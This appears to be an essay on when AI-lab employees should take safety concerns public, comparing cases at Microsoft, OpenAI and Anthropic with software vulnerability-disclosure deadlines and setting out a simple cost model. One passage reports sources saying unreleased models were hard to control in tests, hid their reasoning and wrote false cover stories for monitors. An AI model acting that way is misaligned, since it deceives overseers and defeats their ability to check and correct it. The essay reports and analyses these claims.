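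Jones's position changed when Microsoft made him delete the letter. His manager told him to do it at once and said the legal department would soon explain why. Jones asked for the explanation repeatedly over the following month. By 6 March, almost twelve weeks after the deletion, he still had none, so waiting longer would probably not have helped. He also did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's board. Microsoft controlled whether his warning reached OpenAI's directors, so its silence gave him some reason to think the channel was unsafe, even though the silence was about the deletion and not the flaw. He does not claim that Microsoft punished him, and he still worked there in March.

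The letters of 30 January were external reports. The week before, the news site 404 Media had reported on fake explicit images of Taylor Swift and on a group that shared ways to bypass the guardrails of products such as Microsoft Designer. Jones presented the images as the kind of abuse he had feared, though the reporting does not show that anyone used his technique.

Jones's attempts inside Microsoft produced clearer evidence of failure. The company's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees. Jones received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. He says a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. If so, an employee could use the channel correctly and never reach anyone able to fix the product, which in practice amounts to having no channel,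 and waiting for it to work would have been pointless.

Jones took his concern directly to the product's managers, who dismissed it. After Microsoft refused to withdraw Copilot Designer, he asked it to add a warning and to change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He says it did neither. Whatever reasons Microsoft may have had for keeping the product available, it could have changed the age rating without doing any research or stopping any adult from using the app. If three months of reports hadn't got the rating changed, a fourth month with the same managers probably wouldn't have either.

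Jones, however, gave the board no time to respond. He asked the committee for three independent investigations, and the press reported his letters the same day. The directors might at least have agreed to review the reporting system, which they could have done without deciding whether the product was dangerous. Waiting a few weeks would have been fair to them, but it would also have left the product available to children during that time.

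Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter and declined to say more. CNBC reporters reproduced his results, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), so the problems remained after all of his reports.

Two days after the first story, CNBC reported that Copilot Designer now blocked several of the published prompts, including "pro choice" and requests for teenagers with assault rifles, although "car accident" still produced disturbing images. The timing strongly suggests that publicity got Jones part of what he wanted within days. But this was the easy part, because blocking specific phrases does not stop the model from adding sexual images to innocent requests.

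Reporters could also check Jones's claims by typing the same words into a public product. The invented engineer lacks this advantage because nobody outside her company can test an unreleased model. A newspaper would have to trust her or see her confidential results.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and the firings of October 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he lost his job partly because he took a security concern to board members. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a memo he had written the year before, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. He first shared it with colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to a couple of board members after a security incident. He says he received a formal warning for sending it to them and that, when OpenAI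 fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. The Information had reported that OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

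Both Richard De George's theory and the "Right to Warn" letter would have an employee go to the board before going public. If Aschenbrenner is right about the warning, writing to the board was unsafe, even though his memo got through. He could find that out only by writing to it, and waiting would not have made it safer. If OpenAI is right, his colleagues could still write to the board safely, but they can't tell which account to believe. The written warning, if it exists, would help, because it could show that OpenAI penalised him for contacting the board even if it later fired him for something else.

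On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's (2026) *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The three researchers named by the Journal had all recently posted about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. One had written three weeks earlier that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise the company. But the BBC, in KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, said it understood that OpenAI did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

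These accounts do not establish whether the three were reporting a concern or, if they were, whether they had tried an internal channel first. They may have shared the information as part of ordinary work on testing models. If they were raising a concern, the "Right to Warn" letter recommends the kind of recipient they chose, but OpenAI's policy forbids staff to tell such recipients without authorisation.

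The firings may discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues know that three outspoken people lost their jobs but cannot see the evidence against them.

### Resignations that disclosed opinions

Public resignations had become fairly common by the autumn of 2026. In February that year, Scripps News reported two within a week. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and argued in the New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to manipulate its users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Both gave opinions about their companies' direction.

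Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also claimed that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private but toned them down for the press. That claim came closest to revealing confidential information, but he named nobody and published no document.

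Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He was therefore not accusing Anthropic of ignoring a particular defect.

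The interview mentions no internal report. Coxon's colleagues had discussed similar worries, since one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat in response, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. But no one in a group chat has to investigate or answer, so the message shows only that the worry was widespread. Coxon would have earned his equity if he had waited, but it is hard to see what answer he could have received to a fear about the whole industry.

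Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him and kept working there. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said senior employees were generally the most worried.

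Critics suspect that such warnings help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and inviting regulation that favours large firms. Coxon's lost equity makes it less plausible that he spoke out to help AI companies, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios fairly criticised the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". An employee who shares only her opinion avoids breaking confidentiality but gives outsiders little to check.

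David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After resigning, he argued in the Atlantic that OpenAI released systems and then strengthened their safeguards only when problems emerged. He wanted it to adopt the kind of precautions used in nuclear power and aviation.

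Robinson's evidence included the Hugging Face attack, which was already public, and an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. But his main charge was an opinion about culture rather than a test result. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him saying that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Readers can weigh that judgement by his experience.

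He comes closer than Coxon to explaining why he did not rely on internal channels. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in thinking, but that the company's pace made this next to impossible. The article does not describe a specific report or a response to one. His complaint also doesn't fit the five meanings of failure well. OpenAI's safety track can check whether the right people are deciding about a launch. But no single decision would settle whether the company launches too often, so waiting longer would probably only have given him another launch to report on.

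OpenAI answered that it was working with more external evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down. This response was relevant, but it did not address his claim that the company's culture prevents it from being careful enough.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees doubted whether their companies' most powerful internal models could ever be safe to release. She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, but does not say how many work at either company.

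Unlike Coxon, these sources seem to have disclosed confidential information. They said advanced models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They also described arguments about whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Other statements were opinions, such as the fear that executives would choose profits over safety.

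In August, Anthropic had already publicly described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory models that it never intended to release. The November sources gave a more worrying reason for keeping models internal.

The disclosure seems unlikely to have helped anyone misuse a model, because it contained no method for defeating a safeguard. But it was hard to assess, because the report doesn't include the names of the models that wrote cover stories or how often they did so. The frequency matters because one case in ten thousand tests would call for a different response from one in three.

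Mills does not say what any source had reported internally, to whom, or what response they got. The debates show that colleagues knew about the concerns, and the complaint that executives had become out of touch suggests that some employees felt dismissed, though someone could hold that view without having filed a report. Readers therefore can't tell whether any channel was missing, unsafe or unresponsive, or what more waiting would have achieved. Anonymity doesn't fully explain the gap, because a reporter could ask every source these questions and publish the totals without identifying anyone.

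OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies what the sources said about the tests.

Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Speaking to a congressional committee could be safer than speaking to Axios, at least for OpenAI's staff, because company policy permits reports to Congress. A committee could also ask for the test results that the article lacks.

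### When executives agree and the work continues

By November, the heads of both companies had publicly accepted much of what their worried employees were saying. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that companies would pass only if they understood their models well enough.

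When managers agree with a concern, that is evidence that the reporting procedure worked, because the concern reached the people in charge. But agreement by itself does not make anyone safer. Thiokol's managers accepted Roger Boisjoly's warning about the O-rings and gave him a team, yet the shuttle kept flying with the same joints.

The AI companies agreed, and they did take some action. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August and later cancelled the release of Astra's successor. These steps may have resolved concerns about releasing those models, but not concerns about the companies' own use of them or about the overall pace of development.

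What the employee asked for also matters. Some staff wanted a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. An executive who shares the fear but rejects the pause has dismissed the request, politely and with reasons. Employees should judge those reasons as they would in any other dismissal, and the executive's sympathy should not make them more persuasive.

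The companies had substantive reasons not to pause. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause. Chinese competitors might also catch up. But both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, which gave them a financial reason to keep going. An executive may be right that no company can solve the problem alone, but that leaves the concern unresolved. It then makes sense for an employee to take it to a government, which could set limits for every company at once.

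Public agreement from a company's leaders helps an employee who has a specific danger to report. If the engineer's chief executive had said publicly that the company's safeguards against biological weapons were not good enough, the company would struggle to argue that her fear was unreasonable. She would still need her test results to show that this filter failed.

Many employees responded to Coxon's resignation by organising instead of resigning or leaking. The New York Times spoke to a dozen people across the companies, and six said workers were urging executives to pause. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people who stayed in their jobs to think about the leverage they had by staying.

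A group can press executives without disclosing anything confidential, and a company would find it harder to punish fifty people than one. The group could also make the internal record much clearer by submitting a dated request through the official channel and asking for a written answer. The published accounts describe group chats, private dinners and many open letters, but do not mention such a request.

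## Deadlines for publishing software flaws, and the cost of speaking too early or too late

Most of the AI employees who went public had no deadline for their company to answer them. People who find security flaws in software often set one themselves. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces the process to two questions: "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" The finder keeps asking them until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

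If someone who finds a software flaw publishes it before a repair exists, attackers can use it against people who have no defence, but if they wait, attackers may discover it themselves while the software's users think they are safe. An employee with a safety concern faces a similar choice, and the software industry has more than 25 years of experience with using deadlines to decide when to publish.

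### Deadlines in current use

According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a repair. It has kept this deadline since announcing it in October 2000. The 45 days run from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor gains no time by ignoring its messages. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate, and CERT/CC posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment.

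Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, changed its deadline on 13 November 2026. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing the flaw so that users could install the fix. The *90+30 policy* also allowed a 14-day grace period for a fix that was nearly ready. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

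Silvanovich's reason is that language models help attackers find flaws faster, so someone else is more likely to have already found the flaw Project Zero is keeping secret. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so 30 days of secrecy after the fix no longer protects users much. Google's *Expanding Transparency* states that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. That fits her argument, although a rise in total reports would also produce more duplicates.

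Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other companies' software, announced shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* gives the details.

| Who reports the flaw | Ordinary deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | If the vendor does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, case by case | The 45 days keep running, and CERT/CC may publish early |
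| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | The deadline stays the same |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days |

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) leaves disclosure timelines "open-ended by default", though the company reserves the right to publish in the public interest.

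OpenAI is consistent in setting no deadline, either for vendors to repair their software or for itself to answer an employee's safety concern. Anthropic gives vendors 30 days to repair a serious flaw but promises its employees only a "prompt" investigation. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a launch decision is harder to schedule than a software repair. But Anthropic could do for its employees what it does when a vendor doesn't respond. If an independent body received every internal report left unanswered for 15 days, someone outside the company would have the engineer's report about the faulty filter nearly four weeks before the release.

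### Silence and refusal

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* explains more fully than most whistleblowing rules how the vendor's response should affect the publication date. Its reasons to publish early are that the vendor fails to respond, acts in bad faith, or denies that the flaw exists. If the vendor isn't ready but is making progress in good faith, that is a reason to wait. When the two sides disagree, CERT/CC suggests asking a neutral third party.

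Project Zero used to publish a flaw's details if the vendor called the report invalid or said it would not fix the flaw, and it included its own assessment of the vendor's answer (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). It reasoned that a vendor that does not consider a bug a security problem has no security reason to keep it secret. The new policy does not list such responses among its exceptions.

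The argument applies well to some cases in which an AI company dismisses an employee's report. If the company tells the engineer that split requests are harmless, it will struggle to claim later that she endangered anyone by revealing that the filter lets them through. The argument fails if the company confirms the danger but decides to tolerate it, because then both sides agree that the information could hurt people.

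Reports sometimes go unanswered only because the reporting channel is bad. In 2026 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found access keys belonging to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, in a public code repository. He sent nine emails and got no reply. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined", and in July it joined four allied authorities in advising vendors to acknowledge reports within two or three business days.

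Nobody at CISA had considered the warning and rejected it, so a tenth email would have been no more useful than the first nine. A reporter's question got through because press enquiries go to different people. An employee might therefore try another recipient before concluding that everyone is ignoring her. Going to a reporter, as the researcher finally did, is harder for her, because he owed CISA no duty of confidentiality and she would break hers by showing the reporter her evidence.

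### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Project Zero has published unusually good figures on what happens after it reports a flaw. By 29 July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a repair. Project Zero gives more detail for the 1,927 flaws it reported after it introduced the grace period in February 2015:

- Vendors repaired 1,629 within 90 days.
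- They repaired another 238 within the 14-day grace period.
- Project Zero published the other 60 unrepaired.

If the grace period had already been abolished and vendors had kept the same pace, Project Zero would have published 298 of those flaws, about 15%, before a fix existed, instead of 3%. In most of these cases, users would have been exposed for two weeks at most.

These figures don't show what vendors would have done without a deadline. Project Zero's evidence on that comes mainly from its researchers' own experience. They had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many repairs took over six months while some never came. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another issued security updates twice as often. Vendors may have been improving anyway, and Project Zero chose which examples to mention. It also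 acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying work on other people's reports.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models a public body that sets the disclosure deadline and a vendor that chooses when to release its repair. In the model, the vendor usually takes longer than would be best for society because much of the damage from an attack falls on customers, and the public body can reduce the total harm by shortening the period of secrecy. Arora and Telang later studied real patching times with other co-authors and found that vendors released repairs sooner once a flaw was public. An AI company is in a similar position to the vendor in the model, since most of the victims of a biological attack would be neither its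 customers nor its shareholders.

A deadline can also be too short. Vendors told Project Zero that shortening it immediately would reveal flaws to attackers before anyone could repair them. They also warned that staff might repair a minor flaw before a serious one because only the minor one had a deadline, or give up on a deadline they could not meet. Silvanovich cites these objections as reasons for reducing the period in stages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins still expects the people who maintain software to "burn out and give up", as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. An AI company that had to answer every internal concern within a few days might similarly give up on answering each one properly and send a template reply.

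Publishing an unrepaired flaw has probably become more dangerous as well. Project Zero used to argue that this hardly helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took so much skill that anyone capable of it could find flaws on their own. Language models weaken that argument by supplying some of the skill. Project Zero is betting that AI has increased the danger of publishing late more than the danger of publishing early.

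### How an employee's position differs

A vendor can usually reproduce a software flaw by following the report. Part of the engineer's concern can be checked the same way, because anyone with access to the model can split a request and see whether the filter catches it. But reproducing the result doesn't show whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon, or whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with developers about how severe a flaw is, but severity may be all that people inside an AI company disagree about.

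Publishing a software flaw also lets other people act on it. The vendor can write a fix, and users can install it or switch off the affected feature in the meantime. The public can't repair an AI model's filter, and people who have never used the model can't protect themselves by avoiding it. Publicity about a faulty filter therefore has to work indirectly, by embarrassing the company or prompting a government to act.

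The engineer also has much more to lose than Project Zero's researchers. They follow their employer's policy when they publish a flaw, but she would be breaking her employer's rules and could lose her job.

Their deadlines are also more believable than hers would be. Project Zero has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One of these was Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days. Vendors know from experience that the team will publish. The engineer will probably set such a deadline only once, and if she tells her manager that she will go to the press in 30 days, he may think she is bluffing or fire her before the deadline.

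The biggest difference between Project Zero and an employee is that Project Zero no longer has to decide whether a vendor has failed before it publishes. Its staff used to exchange several messages with a vendor over whether a flaw counted as repaired, but they now find too many flaws to keep doing so. They can publish without settling the question because the details of a repaired flaw still help other engineers, and attackers could probably work them out anyway. If an employee published confidential files about a danger her company had already removed, she would usually do some harm and protect nobody. So besides a deadline, she needs some way to judge whether waiting another day is worthwhile.

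### The value of one more day

Suppose the danger already exists and the engineer is deciding whether to go public today or wait until tomorrow. Six quantities affect the answer:

- q is the chance that her concern is right.
- h is the chance, on any one day, that the danger causes harm if she is right.
- L is the loss if that happens.
- e is the chance that publicity would stop the danger.
- C is the total cost of publicity, in the same units as L.
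- r is the chance, on any one day, that the company fixes the problem or shows her that she was mistaken.

If she waits, she accepts one more day of danger. The expected loss for that day is q × h × L, but publicity would have prevented only a fraction e of it, so waiting costs q × h × L × e. The benefit of waiting is that the company may resolve the matter that day, which would make publicity unnecessary and save C. On average this is worth r × C. Assuming that the internal process continues either way, going public today is better when

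**q × h × L × e > r × C**

The following figures are invented. In every row, L is 1,000, e is 0.8 and C is 20, so the harm would be 50 times as bad as the publicity.

| Situation | q | h | r | Cost of waiting a day | Benefit of waiting a day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is working on her report | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Wait |
| The company has been silent for a long time | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Go public |
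| The company dismisses the report without reasons | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Go public |
| The company dismisses it with good reasons | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.1 | Stay silent |
| The company is working on it, but harm is near | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Go public at once |

The first two rows differ only in the chance that the company will deal with the danger. With these figures, she should go public once r drops below 0.02, which corresponds to an average wait of more than 50 days for an answer or a repair. Long silence lowers r because it is evidence that no answer is coming. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, for example, RCE Security normally publishes if a vendor has not replied within 14 days, because in its experience about 95% of such vendors never do. That is one firm's estimate about software vendors, and an AI company may well be slower but more likely to answer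 in the end.

Silence is weak evidence about whether the engineer is right, so q stays at 0.5. A dismissal can affect both numbers. It makes a repair less likely, which strengthens the case for going public, but the reasons given for it may weaken that case by showing that the danger is smaller than she thought. The two dismissals in the table therefore lead to opposite answers.

If the company dismisses her report, she should stay silent only if its reasons convince her that the chance she is right, q, is below one in eight. If its explanation lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2, the harm from waiting is 0.16 and the benefit is 0.1, so she should still go public. A half-convincing explanation can therefore give her a stronger case for speaking than she had while the company was still investigating.

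The last row shows the imminent-danger exception. The company is responding as well as it did in the first row, and she has no complaint about its procedure, but each day of waiting now does ten times as much harm.

Severity also matters, though Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether it should affect deadlines. Silvanovich of Project Zero argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. That argument addresses only h, the likelihood of discovery. The expected harm from waiting also depends on L, the damage an attack would do, which Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws takes into account. Project Zero's better argument is that a single deadline leaves nothing to negotiate.

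One objection to the rule is that it compares going public today only with going public tomorrow, not with never doing so. If r were zero, following the rule would mean publishing over a trivial danger. To guard against this, she can also compare going public now with permanent silence. If h and r stay constant, the chance that harm comes before a resolution, given that she is right, is h ÷ (h + r). Going public is then better than silence when q × h × L × e exceeds (r + h) × C. In the second row the right side rises only from 0.2 to 0.22, and none of the five answers changes.

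### A danger that starts on a known date

The table does not quite fit the engineer's case, because outsiders can't misuse the model before its release on 19 October. Until then h is close to zero, so under the rule she should always wait. But publicity takes time to work, so each day she waits before the release makes it less likely to work in time.

For a danger with a starting date, she should ask how much e falls each day. Suppose, again with invented figures, that if she is right the release has a 0.05 chance of causing the harm. Three weeks beforehand, a day's delay might lower e by 0.01. The expected loss from that delay would be 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 0.25, well below the 1.0 she gains by waiting a day while the company is working on her report. In the last week, a day's delay might lower e by 0.1, making the expected loss 2.5, so she should go public even if the company is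 still working on the report.

The best time to go public may come before an employee feels ready to give up on the company. By the night before the Challenger launch, a call to a newspaper could have achieved almost nothing.

### What the numbers leave out

The engineer would have to guess every input. Security researchers can at least estimate r from past cases. If vendors had repaired Project Zero's flaws at a steady rate, its figures would imply that each unrepaired flaw had about a 2% chance of being fixed on any given day. AI companies publish nothing comparable on how they handle safety concerns. She has even less evidence for h, and two sensible people could easily choose values that differ by a factor of a hundred. The rule cannot give her a date, but she can use it to decide what to ask the company, such as whether anyone is working on the filter and when they expect to finish.

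The engineer may also be biased. She found and reported the flaw, and she may be angry after weeks without an answer, all of which can raise her estimate of q without new evidence. The Liechtenstein doctor who accused a colleague of killing patients believed his accusation but had not checked it properly. The engineer should ask someone who doubts her concern to estimate q before she relies on her own figure. If ten colleagues know about the filter and each decides alone, the one with the most alarming estimate will speak first, even if the other nine have good reasons to wait. Comparing estimates first would reduce that risk.

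C depends heavily on what she reveals. If she published the trick that defeats the filter, C might be 200 instead of 20. After a long silence, the benefit of waiting would then be 2.0 and the loss 0.4, so she should keep waiting. If she left the trick out, C would stay near 20. Fewer people might believe her, but even if that cut e from 0.8 to 0.6, the loss from waiting would be 0.3 and the benefit 0.2, so she should go public.

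Security researchers disagree about how safe it is to announce a flaw without the details. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product had it and when the deadline would expire (Willis, 2025). The team thinks this tells attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows that a particular feature has a flaw can often find it. For the engineer, the risk of giving a hint depends largely on the release date. Outsiders can do little with a hint before 19 October, but after that anyone who reads in a newspaper that the filter is weak can start experimenting, which would raise C.

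C also includes the consequences for the employee herself. If losing her job accounts for 15 of the 20, a law that reliably protected her would cut C to 5 and the benefit of waiting from 1.0 to 0.25. She would then do better to go public while the company was still working on her report. This is an argument for protecting employees only once a failure condition is met, because the prospect of losing her job keeps C high while the company is likely to respond. But a company can misuse this effect by threatening people who speak. Harsher threats raise C, so a frightened employee will wait longer even though the danger is the same.

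Finally, going public may change the internal process. Publicity can speed it up, as it seems to have done when Microsoft blocked some of Shane Jones's prompts within days. But if the company fires the engineer, she loses access to the model and can no longer test the fix.
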